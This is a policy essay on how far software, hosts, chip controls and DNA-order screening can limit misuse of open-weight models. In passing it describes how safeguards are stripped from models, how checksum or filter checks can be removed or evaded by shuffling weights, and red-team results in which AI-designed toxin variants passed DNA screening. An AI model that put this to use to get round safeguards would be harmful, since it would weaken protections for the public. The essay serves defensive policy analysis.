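Tse and colleagues argue that misuse of the largest open-weight models "is concentrated among well-resourced actors", because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise. The argument serves the interests of Z.AI, where some of them work, but it is partly right. A teenager with a gaming computer can't run Kimi K3 at a useful speed, and probably won't spend $64 an hour to use it without its safeguards.

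But $64 an hour is a low threshold for "well-resourced". A fraudster who expects to steal $50,000 could pay for several weeks. An attacker can rent the machine, so its purchase price makes the barrier look higher than it is. The rental company may check his identity, and he needs a way to pay that doesn't lead back to him.

Expertise is less of an obstacle because, as Tse and colleagues note, one professional team can strip a model's safeguards for everyone. People who download a stripped copy of one of the largest models still need the hardware to run it, which stops some of them. However, the team could also run the model on its own servers and sell access. Customers would then need only a browser, and each would pay a small part of the rent because many of them would share the same chips.

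Hardware costs also don't prevent harms that small models can already cause. A gaming computer can run the image models that people use to make fake nudes, and models of modest size can write convincing scam messages. The cost matters most where the largest models have a clear advantage, such as finding and exploiting new flaws in software. Attackers also have more reason to pay for the hardware in these cases. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous capability more when the model is larger.

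## Could software, hosting companies or chips refuse to run a released model?

An attacker who can pay for the hardware also needs software to run the model, and for the largest models he will usually need somebody else's machines. The software's developers, the hosting company and the chipmaker could each try to stop him. How well a refusal works depends on whether he can undo it. He can rewrite any program on his own computer but not a hosting company's checks, and chips fall somewhere in between.

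### Programs on the user's own machine

Free programs for running open-weight models are easy to find. llama.cpp works on ordinary computers, Ollama lets a user download and start a model with one command, and vLLM serves many users at once from data-centre chips. All three are open source, so anyone may read, change and republish the code.

The maintainers of llama.cpp could try to block a stripped version of GLM-5.3 by having the program calculate the checksum of each file it loads and stop if the checksum is on a list. A user who objected could delete the few lines that do this and rebuild the program, keep using last month's version, or alter the file slightly so that its checksum no longer matches, as an uploader can on a hub. Only one person has to remove the check, since everyone else can download the modified program, just as they download models that someone else has abliterated.

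The maintainers could instead add an external filter, such as a guard model (a second model that screens requests and answers). The choice of model file would then matter less, but users could switch the filter off. Stable Diffusion came with a filter like this that replaced images it classified as sexual with a black picture. In one of the most common software libraries for running the model, users could disable the filter by changing one setting.

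Such filters still offer some protection against accidents and casual misuse, and Tse and colleagues add that they give application developers a starting point. They work best where the person who controls the machine isn't the one who might misuse it. If a school installs a local chatbot with a guard model, a pupil without the administrator's password can't turn the guard off. A programmer who builds a customer-service bot will probably leave the guard on if it is on by default and doesn't slow the bot much. He may well not add one himself, judging by how rarely AI Forensics found output moderation in Hugging Face Spaces.

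Defaults also affect which version of a model people get. Someone who types the name of a Llama model into Ollama gets Meta's version, which refuses some requests. But Ollama's library has offered models labelled "uncensored", so a user who wants one only has to type a different name.

### What a hosting company can see

Some hosting companies run a model themselves and charge for each request. They receive every question and produce every answer on their own machines, so they have the control over their own customers that the developer gave up by publishing the weights. Tse and colleagues therefore regard customer checks and usage monitoring by hosts and model hubs as the main controls left after release.

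Other companies rent out the machines and leave the rest to the customer. They know the account, the payment details, the number of chips, the hours and the network traffic. They generally don't inspect what customers store or compute, because customers pay for confidentiality. Measurements from outside don't help much either, because an abliterated copy of GLM-5.3 has as many weights as the original, takes up the same memory and uses about the same power.

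Hosting companies' terms of service usually forbid harmful acts but include little about particular models. Amazon's cloud terms, for example, prohibit fraud and attacks on other people's systems. Amazon can therefore close an account after a victim complains, but there is no victim to complain when a customer privately asks a model stripped of its safeguards for advice on a pathogen.

A host that runs the model and sells its answers can refuse individual requests, but a host that rents out machines can mostly only refuse customers. An attacker who knows this will rent machines if he has the skill to set up a large model on them. Filtering requests still matters for people without that skill, unless some host offers a ready-to-use model with its safeguards removed.

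### A host that sells a model without refusals

At least one company reportedly sells access to open-weight models with their safeguards removed. *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month* (Mills, 2026), published on the small site Auton AI News, describes Abliteration.ai, a start-up that was incorporated in March 2026 and began selling this access in September. Plans start at $20 a month, and the models include a version of GLM-5.3. Customers can connect software they wrote for OpenAI's models with few changes. The company advertises to security testers and to firms that generate training data, and it offers business customers audit logs and filtering rules that they set themselves.

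The ten-minute removals cited in the article come from the Financial Times' tests of other products, Google and Meta models, in May, four months before the service opened. Mills also reports that Abliteration.ai's own models wrote code to steal passwords from the Chrome browser and gave instructions for culturing dangerous pathogens, but does not name the testers. The article is therefore weak evidence of how dangerous the service is. Its claim that the service exists is easier to believe, since putting a stripped model on a rented server and charging for it takes no technical breakthrough.

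GLM-5.3 needs eight chips, which cost about $16 an hour at the rental prices estimated earlier. A month's subscription costs as much as renting them for 75 minutes. A service like this removes most of the hardware obstacle for casual users, which is probably its main effect on risk. A skilled attacker with money gains less and has to let an outside company handle his requests.

A company of this kind is also easier to act against than a file. It needs a website, a way to take payments and a supply of chips, and the businesses that provide them can stop serving it. Payment processors pressured Civitai into banning models of real people. The police could also ask for the company's customer records. Closing the company would leave the weights in circulation, and a competitor could open the next day, but it would need the same kinds of suppliers.

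### Do cloud companies have to know their customers?

The US Commerce Department proposed a general know-your-customer rule for cloud companies in January 2024. According to the law firm Blank Rome, American providers and their foreign resellers would have had to verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting duty would not have covered foreign customers who only ran a finished model, though they would still have had to identify themselves.

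The consultation closed in April 2024, and Digital Policy Alert's *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order* records no later step. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, lists the rule as not enacted.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) told the department that programmes to detect and deter abuse would work better than identity checks. Its members would have borne the cost of the checks, but its argument has merit. Identity checks don't show a host what customers do with their accounts, and criminals can buy stolen identities to pass them. But abuse detection depends on visible signs, which a rented machine running a model may not give. The two probably work better together, because a customer whose real name is on file has more to lose if somebody later traces an attack to his account.

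Since then, Congress and the Commerce Department have concentrated on Chinese companies that rent chips abroad because they are not allowed to buy them. The Remote Access Security Act would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulate cloud access to controlled chips as it does exports. It passed the House by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, as Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports, but it had not become law by mid-November. A milder bill, which *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) describes, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries.

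BIS then acted without waiting for Congress. It announced a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026). The rule requires a licence to knowingly supply advanced chips to a data centre that gives certain companies more than a set amount of computing power. These companies have their headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in a group of countries that includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A data centre already above this threshold has 90 days to get a licence to continue serving them.

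The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If a foreign data centre won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a violation. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), WilmerHale doubts that BIS has the legal authority for all of this, because BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export.

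This is the closest thing to a mandatory customer check in the American rules described here, and it would barely touch the misuse of a released model. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which BIS calculates by multiplying a chip's trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each number it works on. An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the threshold corresponds to

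$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{1{,}979 \times 8} \approx 758$$

TechCrunch put the rule's limit at about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Hyperstack ran Kimi K3, the largest model discussed so far, on 32 of these chips, about 4% of the limit. Holding Kimi K3 for full fine-tuning would take 560 chips, which is still under the limit. The rule also depends on where a customer is headquartered, so a fraud ring in London could rent any number of chips.

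The rule could affect open-weight models earlier, during training. NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule* reports that American officials have accused Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K3, of using Nvidia chips through data centres in East Asia. If companies like Moonshot lose that access, their next models may be later or weaker. Nvidia has gone further and stopped selling to buyers that rent more than half of their chips to Chinese firms. These restrictions don't withdraw models people have already downloaded, though the ownership checks could make it easier to add a broader duty later.

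### How a chip can keep weights secret

A developer could avoid publishing readable weights in the first place. It could distribute an encrypted file and let only approved software decrypt it, inside a protected area of the customer's chip. This area is called a trusted execution environment, and Nvidia has sold data-centre chips with one since the H100. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check signatures made with it.
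2. When the customer starts the model's software, the chip calculates a fingerprint of that software and signs it. This step is called attestation.
3. The developer's server checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprint matches a version it has approved.
4. If both are in order, the server sends the key for the weights through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area.
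5. The chip decrypts the weights there and runs the model. The machine's owner can send requests and receive answers but cannot read or copy the weights.

The approved software could include a filter. If the owner removed it, the software's fingerprint would change and step 3 would fail. The developer could also issue keys that expire after a month. If it found a serious fault, it would stop renewing keys for the old version and supply a corrected version. Encryption could therefore let the developer patch and recall a model after release, which it can't do with an ordinary release.

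However, a model released this way would no longer be open-weight in the usual sense, because researchers could not examine the weights and users could fine-tune the model only in ways the developer had approved. It would be closer to a hosted model that runs in the customer's building. This may be enough for a hospital that needs to keep patient records on its own premises, but not for someone who wants to study the model or adapt it freely.

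De Gregorio (2025), in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs*, suggests a compromise in which most of a model is open and only some layers or high-risk functions require a key, though he considers this technically challenging. Tse and colleagues describe encrypted weights and keys held by the chip as promising but not yet demonstrated for a frontier model.

Researchers have repeatedly broken trusted execution environments, particularly when they had physical access to the machine. This is a bigger problem for weights than for, say, one company's payroll data, because a single success makes the model public for good. If $n$ customers hold encrypted copies and each has an independent chance $q$ of extracting the weights, the chance that somebody succeeds is

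$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

If each of a thousand customers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the decrypted model, the chance that at least one does is about 63%. Both inputs are illustrative, and a developer could reduce the risk by giving copies to fewer customers and checking them first. But the more customers receive the file, the more likely it is that encryption will only delay an ordinary release.

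### Why public weights are different

These measures work only while no outsider has an unencrypted copy of the weights. Once unencrypted weights are public, an attacker can load them onto any chip with enough memory, without the developer's key or approved software. De Gregorio makes the same point about protected hardware, access controls and monitoring, which a user bypasses by running the model independently.

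To stop a public model, the chip itself would have to recognise the model and decline to run it. That is much harder than keeping a secret, because the attacker can change the file until the chip no longer recognises it. He can do so without making the model any worse. A typical layer multiplies its input $x$ by a table of weights $W_1$, applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each resulting number and multiplies by a second table $W_2$. If he shuffles the rows of the first table and the columns of the second in the same way, which mathematicians write with a permutation matrix $P$, the result stays the same:

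$$(W_2 P^{\top})\,\sigma(P W_1 x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x).$$

An attacker can shuffle a model's weights so that the file no longer matches the original number by number, but the model still gives the same answers. A better test could check for features that survive shuffling, but the attacker could privately try further changes on a chip he owned until one got past it. Large models are also spread over many chips, so each chip could check only a fragment of the model.

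In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards that slowed down when they detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, so that more cards would be left for gamers. Nvidia soon released, by mistake, a driver that removed the limit from one of the cards, and by 2022 miners had software that restored full speed on most of the later ones. Ethereum mining was also an easier target than a released AI model would be, since all miners had to run the same algorithm.

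The alternative is a chip that runs only programs with a valid licence, so it would not need to recognise Kimi K3. Games consoles already work roughly this way, although hobbyists have broken into many of them.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy research institute, explored two related ideas in a 2024 working paper on hardware-enabled governance. Under "offline licensing", a chip would stop working properly unless its owner regularly obtained a new licence, which a regulator could withhold. Under a "fixed set", a chip would exchange data at full speed only with a small group of other chips, making it hard to assemble a large training cluster. The fixed set would do little to stop people from running released models, since groups of eight to 32 chips are enough to run them.

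In 2025, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues proposed a more adaptable system called "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees". A secure processor next to the AI chip would monitor the chip's work and enforce rules that could change over time, inside an enclosure designed to resist tampering. In principle, one rule could require every large language model to run with an approved filter. The processor would still have to recognise that a program was a large language model, but this is easier than telling one model from another.

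Even a perfect design would not restrict chips that have already been sold. If manufacturers introduced it in 2028 and the number of AI chips in use doubled every year, unrestricted chips would make up at most an eighth of the total by 2031. That might hamper someone who needed a hundred thousand of them, but an attacker with a public model needs a few dozen at most. The attacker could also run a smaller model on a gaming card, or a large one slowly from ordinary memory, and these proposals would normally cover neither.

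### What chip makers already track

The part of chip control that has advanced furthest is location. A server at a known place sends a question to the chip, the chip signs an answer with its built-in key and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes $t$ milliseconds, the chip can be at most

$$d_{\max} = 200 \times \frac{t}{2}\ \text{km}$$

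away. A reply after 10 milliseconds puts it within 1,000 km. A smuggler can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software estimates where chips are from network delays and data the chips report, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The data centre installs the software. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that, on the two newest generations of chips, the software also uses attestation to confirm that the hardware is genuine. Jacobs stresses in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software only monitors. Nvidia can't use it to disable a chip or change what it does.

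Jacobs also expected the software to do little against smuggling, because operators could decline to install it. Nvidia has since made it compulsory for specialist cloud companies outside the United States. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips, but that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

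The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would have required advanced chips to have location verification before export, starting within 180 days of the bill becoming law, according to the text quoted in TechRadar's *Congress wants geotracking tech in high-end GPUs*. The version that a House committee passed 42–0 in March 2026 required neither location tracking nor a remote off switch, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

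By early December, leaders of both chambers had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, which Congress still had to pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* describes the requirement at that point as a mechanism for tracking either location or inventory. The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which has its own provisions against Chinese firms renting chips abroad.

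| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Effect on weights that are already public |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted execution environments with attestation | On sale | None |
| Location reports | In use on over 100,000 Nvidia chips | None |
| Legal duty to track exported chips | In a bill that has not become law | None |
| Encrypted release of a frontier model | Early research, not shown at that scale | None, though it could keep the next model from becoming public |
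| Chips that run only licensed work | Proposed | Could block them on new chips, if the protection held |

### Privacy, power and evasion

People run models on their own machines partly so that nobody reads what they type. If every host had to screen requests, its filter would process patients' notes and lawyers' drafts as well as the rare request for a weapon. Supporters of hardware controls reply that attestation could prove that a filter had run without showing anyone the text. That would help protect privacy as long as the filter never had to report what it found, but then the police would not learn of blocked requests and could not follow them up.

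Trusted execution environments can also work against monitoring. Cloud companies offer them mainly to assure customers that the host cannot see their data, but a customer can use one to hide a stripped model from the host too. The host could accept only software whose fingerprint it had approved, but then it would be deciding what each customer may run.

Licensed chips would concentrate that decision much further. Whoever issued the licences could shut down a competitor, a foreign hospital or a government's critics, and anyone who stole the signing key might be able to do the same. Nvidia would be an awkward choice of issuer because it already dominates the market and is buying the largest model hub. A single government would be an awkward choice too. The flexible scheme's designers suggest requiring several parties to agree before the rules change, and lawmakers could limit the licensing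 requirement to data-centre chips. These safeguards would reduce the danger of abuse but make the system slower to respond. They would also have to be credible to foreign buyers, who could otherwise turn to chips made in China.

People could also evade restrictions on chips, as some appear to have done with existing export controls. American authorities believe that billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips have reached Chinese buyers through third parties, Tom's Hardware reports. The research group C4ADS linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to one Singapore-based company, Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing. Imperfect controls can still slow the training of the next frontier model, as their supporters usually argue, because smuggling takes money and time and a large cluster is hard to hide. That argument doesn't apply to someone who wants to run a model that is already public, who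 needs four or five servers at most and can rent them legally under a borrowed name.

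## Does screening DNA orders still work if a model has helped the customer?

A large model running without its safeguards can give an attacker only text. For a biological attack, he also needs a pathogen or a toxin, and if he has to build it from DNA, he will usually have to buy the DNA. 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026) reports that laboratories have long ordered synthetic DNA from companies online, although some now own machines that make it on site. The company sees which sequence a customer wants before supplying it, and can refuse the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* therefore describes these companies as one of the few chokepoints between biological know-how on a computer and the ability to use it.

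Screening of DNA orders predates chatbots. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from chemically synthesised DNA, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the first American efforts to prevent misuse back to that event. In 2009 the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group, adopted a common voluntary standard, which it has since updated twice, according to *ADAPT*.

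How much a model complicates screening depends on the kind of help it gives. If a chatbot explains published research to a customer, he orders the same sequence he would have ordered after reading the papers himself, and the company's software can recognise it just as well. But a specialised design model can propose a new sequence intended to do the same job as a known one, and the software may not recognise it. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* similarly distinguishes tools such as AlphaFold, which predict a protein's shape and mainly help people understand existing biology, from models that write new sequences.

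### From order to parcel

A company that screens its orders goes through roughly four steps:

1. It checks the customer. The company wants to know whether the buyer is who he claims to be and has a legitimate use for the material. US health department guidance, as summarised by ASPR, the department's preparedness office, recommends verifying everyone who will receive a dangerous sequence and keeping records of each transfer.
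2. Software compares the sequence with a database. If the closest match is a "sequence of concern", meaning a stretch of DNA associated with a dangerous pathogen or toxin, the software flags the order. Otherwise it clears it.
3. Staff review the flagged orders. They look into the customer, the institution and the intended use.
4. The company makes the DNA, delays the order or refuses it, and it may report the customer to the authorities.

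Jason Gammack, an executive at a DNA company, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that these checks cost money, delay some orders and occasionally mean turning a customer away. A competitor that skips them may get the sale.

### False alarms and missed matches

Screening software matches sequences by resemblance, which is only a rough guide to danger. A dangerous bacterium shares many ordinary genes with harmless relatives, so software that looks mainly at which organism a sequence comes from will flag some harmless orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a test of BLAST, the standard program for finding similar sequences, in which an average of 34% of the results wrongly indicated a similarity to pathogens or toxins.

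Even a much lower rate of false alarms creates a lot of work, because dangerous orders are so rare. Let $p$ be the share of orders that are dangerous, $d$ the share of those that the software flags, and $f$ the share of harmless orders that it flags by mistake. The share of flagged orders that are really dangerous is

$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose, for illustration, that one order in 100,000 is dangerous and that the software catches 97% of dangerous orders but also flags 1% of harmless ones. About one flagged order in a thousand would then be dangerous. Reviewers who have cleared hundreds of harmless orders in a row may check the next customer less carefully. The 2024 US screening framework eased this problem somewhat by letting companies exempt sequences that technically counted as dangerous but posed no known risk, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

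The opposite error is to clear a sequence that is dangerous but resembles nothing on the list. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that today's systems can rule out only known hazards and their close variants. It also argues that checking the customer is a separate safeguard that cannot replace checking the sequence. Software that predicted what a sequence does, whatever it looks like, would reduce both errors, but companies don't yet have any ready for use.

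### Most of 38 companies shipped

The most worrying test covered whole companies, not just their software. Researchers with ties to MIT ran a red-team exercise, playing the attacker to find weaknesses. They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, in the name of a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* reports that 36 of 38 companies shipped fragments sufficient to reconstruct the virus's genome. The 36 included 12 of the 13 IGSC members in the test, which had promised to screen orders.

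An organisation without a laboratory should have had trouble passing the customer check, however good the sequence software was. Two companies did not ship, which suggests the others could also have done better with the methods available at the time.

The exercise has limits as evidence about AI. Its designers understood screening well, so it is better evidence of what an expert could obtain than of what a novice with a chatbot could. Turning fragments of a genome into a virus also takes laboratory work. But the exercise is closer to a real purchase than any test of software alone, and good software would not help much if the company accepted a poor explanation from the customer.

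### A repair against tools that were already public

In October 2023, Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used AI to design variants of the toxin ricin and tested whether DNA screening would catch them. eWeek's *'Up to 100%' of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that up to 100% of the variants got past two major companies' screening methods. The Tech (2025) says there were four companies and virtually all of the sequences passed. When Horvitz's team brought a paper on this to a workshop, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised against distributing it.

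The team then worked with the makers of screening software before publishing anything. The full study, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, came out in *Science* two years after the pilot. It used open-source design tools to rewrite a range of dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that screening software could not reliably detect the results. In every case, at least one tool missed some variants. The repaired software flagged 97% of the redesigned sequences, according to *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening*.

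Screening caught almost none of the ricin variants in the pilot and 97% of the variants in the later study, where about 3% still got through. Because the samples differed, comparing these figures doesn't show exactly how much the repair helped. The improvement mattered most for the variants that the researchers thought most likely to keep working.

The design tools stayed public after the repair, and nobody recalled them, added refusals to them or monitored their users. The makers of the screening software changed their own product instead, so a customer who placed an order the next day faced the new version even if he had an old copy of the design tool. This is the clearest case so far of a defender adapting to models that are already out. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out that the software makers shipped the repair before the paper appeared,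 so it reached customers before most of them could have read about the flaw.

The remaining 3% is probably less useful to an attacker than it sounds. The researchers ran their tests on a computer and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) cites later laboratory work on harmless proteins, which suggests that the design tools tested may not be good enough to make a protein that still works and looks different enough to pass screening. A customer who doesn't know which variants work would have to order several, and each is another chance to get caught. If the software missed each variant independently 3% of the time, two would both get through about once in 1,100 attempts. Variants of the same protein resemble one another, so both would get through more often than that.

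### The same software on shorter pieces

Wittmann and colleagues then tested whether the repaired software could also recognise these proteins from pieces of their genes, since an attacker might not order a whole gene. They cut 5,505 dangerous sequences, most of them AI redesigns, into about 700,000 overlapping fragments of various lengths and ran the fragments through four screening tools. For comparison, they did the same with 1,036 harmless proteins.

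They scored each tool with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which counts both kinds of error. With $tp$ and $tn$ for the dangerous and harmless sequences that the tool judged correctly, $fp$ for false alarms and $fn$ for misses, it is

$$\frac{tp \times tn - fp \times fn}{\sqrt{(tp+fp)(tp+fn)(tn+fp)(tn+fn)}}.$$

A perfect tool scores 1, and guessing scores about 0. On a test with equal numbers of dangerous and harmless sequences, a tool that classifies 90% of each correctly scores 0.8, and one that classifies 75% of each correctly scores 0.5. The tools in the study scored from about 0.5 to 0.8 on fragments of 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA). Those scores don't correspond exactly to these percentages because the study's sample contained more dangerous sequences than harmless ones.

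Two of the four tools did about as well on such fragments as on whole sequences, without further changes. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous fragments and one raised too many false alarms, but newer versions of both did better. Wittmann and colleagues conclude that screening would still be likely to flag orders from even a determined adversary.

That conclusion needs some qualification because the sample included only sequences that at least three of the four tools had flagged when whole, so it mostly left out sequences the tools had already missed. The study also counted a sequence as caught if the software flagged any of its fragments, which makes sense when all the fragments arrive in the same order. Several of the researchers work for companies that make screening software or sell DNA, but they did publish the uneven results. They keep the test sequences under controlled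 access so that attackers can't use them as a guide.

Matching will stop working against AI designs if future tools can make functional proteins that barely resemble natural ones. Wittmann and colleagues think current tools mostly cannot do this. The same seems true of whole genomes. AI has designed working viruses that infect bacteria, but *ADAPT* reports that they still look enough like natural ones for existing methods to detect them. Whether screening can keep pace with better design tools depends partly on money, because somebody has to pay for updates, test them and make sure companies install them.

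### Who has to screen

The US framework of April 2024 required researchers with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that screened it, and it relied mostly on the companies' own word that they did. An executive order of 5 May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was due within months but took until November 2026. In the meantime, a tighter standard was due to start on 13 October 2026, requiring companies to catch sequences whose function makes them dangerous. Eleven days before that date, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued the promised guidance.

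The White House published the new national policy on 5 November. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at an American non-profit, describes it as a workable system with verification and penalties behind it. The main requirements are these:

- Suppliers must send every order of 50 or more nucleotides through a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The old framework started at 200.
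- They must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.
- NIST will red-team suppliers as well as software, which would test the part of the process that failed in the influenza exercise.
- Researchers who buy elsewhere can lose their funding at once and be ineligible for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the health department will keep a public list of approved suppliers. The new duties do not cover purchases by private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A supplier that serves both these customers and those the policy covers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president can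 also revise the policy, and NIST's duties depend on funding. 王 reports that Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, told *Science* that NIST has to do a great deal in a short time and may not get the money.

Congress could close the gap for private buyers. The Senate bill S. 3741 would have the Secretary of Commerce require all gene synthesis companies to screen orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* lists a House bill that was introduced in August and sent to the Energy and Commerce Committee. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in its next term, which begins in January. If the bills don't pass before then, they will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

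| Measure | Whom it binds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US national policy | Researchers with federal life-science funding and, through them, their suppliers | Issued 5 November 2026, full effect in October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | Would bind gene synthesis companies generally | Introduced January 2026, not law by mid-November |
| H.R. 10197 | Would cover DNA synthesis in interstate and foreign commerce | Introduced August 2026, not law by mid-November |
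| UK screening guidance | Nobody by law | Published October 2024 |
| EU Biotech Act | Would bind suppliers in the EU | Proposed by the European Commission in December 2025 |

Support for a binding law is unusually broad. GEN's *Open Letter* (June 2026) calls for mandatory screening and recordkeeping. Its signatories include the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. AI companies give up little by supporting rules for another industry, but major DNA companies also want the rules, because a law would make their less careful competitors bear the same costs. Gammack prefers a national law to state rules such as those in California's Assembly Bill 1864, because customers can easily order from another state.

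### The weakest supplier

A customer can also order from another country. ChinaTalk estimates that China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis companies and suggests putting screening on the agenda of the US-China AI talks. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that if the United States requires screening from everyone who sells there, foreign suppliers may adopt it without a treaty to keep their American customers. Suppliers that don't sell to Americans wouldn't have this incentive.

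If supplier $j$ catches a dangerous order with probability $d_j$, a customer who knows which supplier is the most careless faces a risk of only

$$\min_j d_j.$$

An attacker can look for the least careful supplier, just as they can choose the most useful model anyone has released. One bad supplier can undo the work of many good ones, but only for a customer who knows which one it is. Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), who work for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, therefore want policies to leave attackers unsure which suppliers might let an order through (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). They would like more than 80% of companies to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. If both figures applied to a supplier chosen at random, the chance of getting caught would be about 72%. The new American policy's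 public list of approved suppliers may reduce this uncertainty, though honest laboratories need some way to find out where they may buy.

DNA suppliers are easier to improve than released models, because a careless company can lose its customers, get a new owner or come under a new law. After that, new attackers can't exploit its past carelessness.

A customer could also divide a design among several companies so that none of them sees the whole. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, raised this concern about the new American policy, 王 reports. Researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel have addressed part of the problem with GED, an algorithm that considers all the fragments in an order together and estimates how hard it would be to assemble them into a known toxin gene. In the researchers' test, GED caught every disguised sequence with no false alarms, according to Tin Tức TTXVN's *Israel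 phát triển công cụ ngăn việc lợi dụng ADN tổng hợp*. It may not do as well on live orders, and it only compares fragments within a single order. To catch a design spread across companies, somebody would have to compare orders from all of them. A screener that works for many suppliers could do this in principle, but customers might object because their orders reveal what they are researching.

Benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA inside a laboratory, let their owners produce it without placing an order. The new policy requires these machines to run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This resembles the proposals for AI chips that run only licensed programs, and it shares their weakness of covering only new machines. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University told *Science* that many older synthesizers are already in use. The policy encourages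 but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange them.

### What the customer still has to do himself

An attacker who gets the DNA still has to do the laboratory work, and chatbots seem to have been of limited help with it so far. In 2025, a research organisation called Active Site tested novices in a real laboratory with and without language models, and the models gave them no clear advantage. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and RAND later read the participants' conversations with the models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *OUR PICKS*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so the novices' lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle.

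The novices' failure is only partly reassuring. Better models might not have done much for untrained hands, but the novices also got wrong advice, which developers can reduce, and the models in the study date from 2025. The Decoder reports that AI systems now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures, though answering a question is easier than carrying out the procedure. Automation could also take over some of the manual work. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%, though people still had to keep the laboratory running. A company that rents out such a laboratory could also check its customers, as a DNA supplier does.

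Screening probably makes the least difference to complete novices, who would fail in the laboratory anyway, and to experts with access to dangerous organisms through their jobs. It matters most for people in between, who could do the laboratory work but have no legitimate way to get the material. Esvelt hopes that the new policy will lead companies to screen all their customers, which would hinder skilled people acting alone. If chatbots enable more novices to do the work, screening will become more valuable because there will be more attackers for it to stop.

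Screening does nothing against attacks that need no synthetic DNA. The anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, contained bacteria grown from an existing strain. Chemical weapons don't require synthetic DNA either. Gronvall adds that biologists can alter organisms in many ways without synthesising anything from scratch. She supports screening but would put more money into vaccines and into preparing hospitals for an outbreak, which would help however an attacker got the pathogen, and also if the outbreak was natural or accidental.

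## Can software be repaired before open models can attack it?

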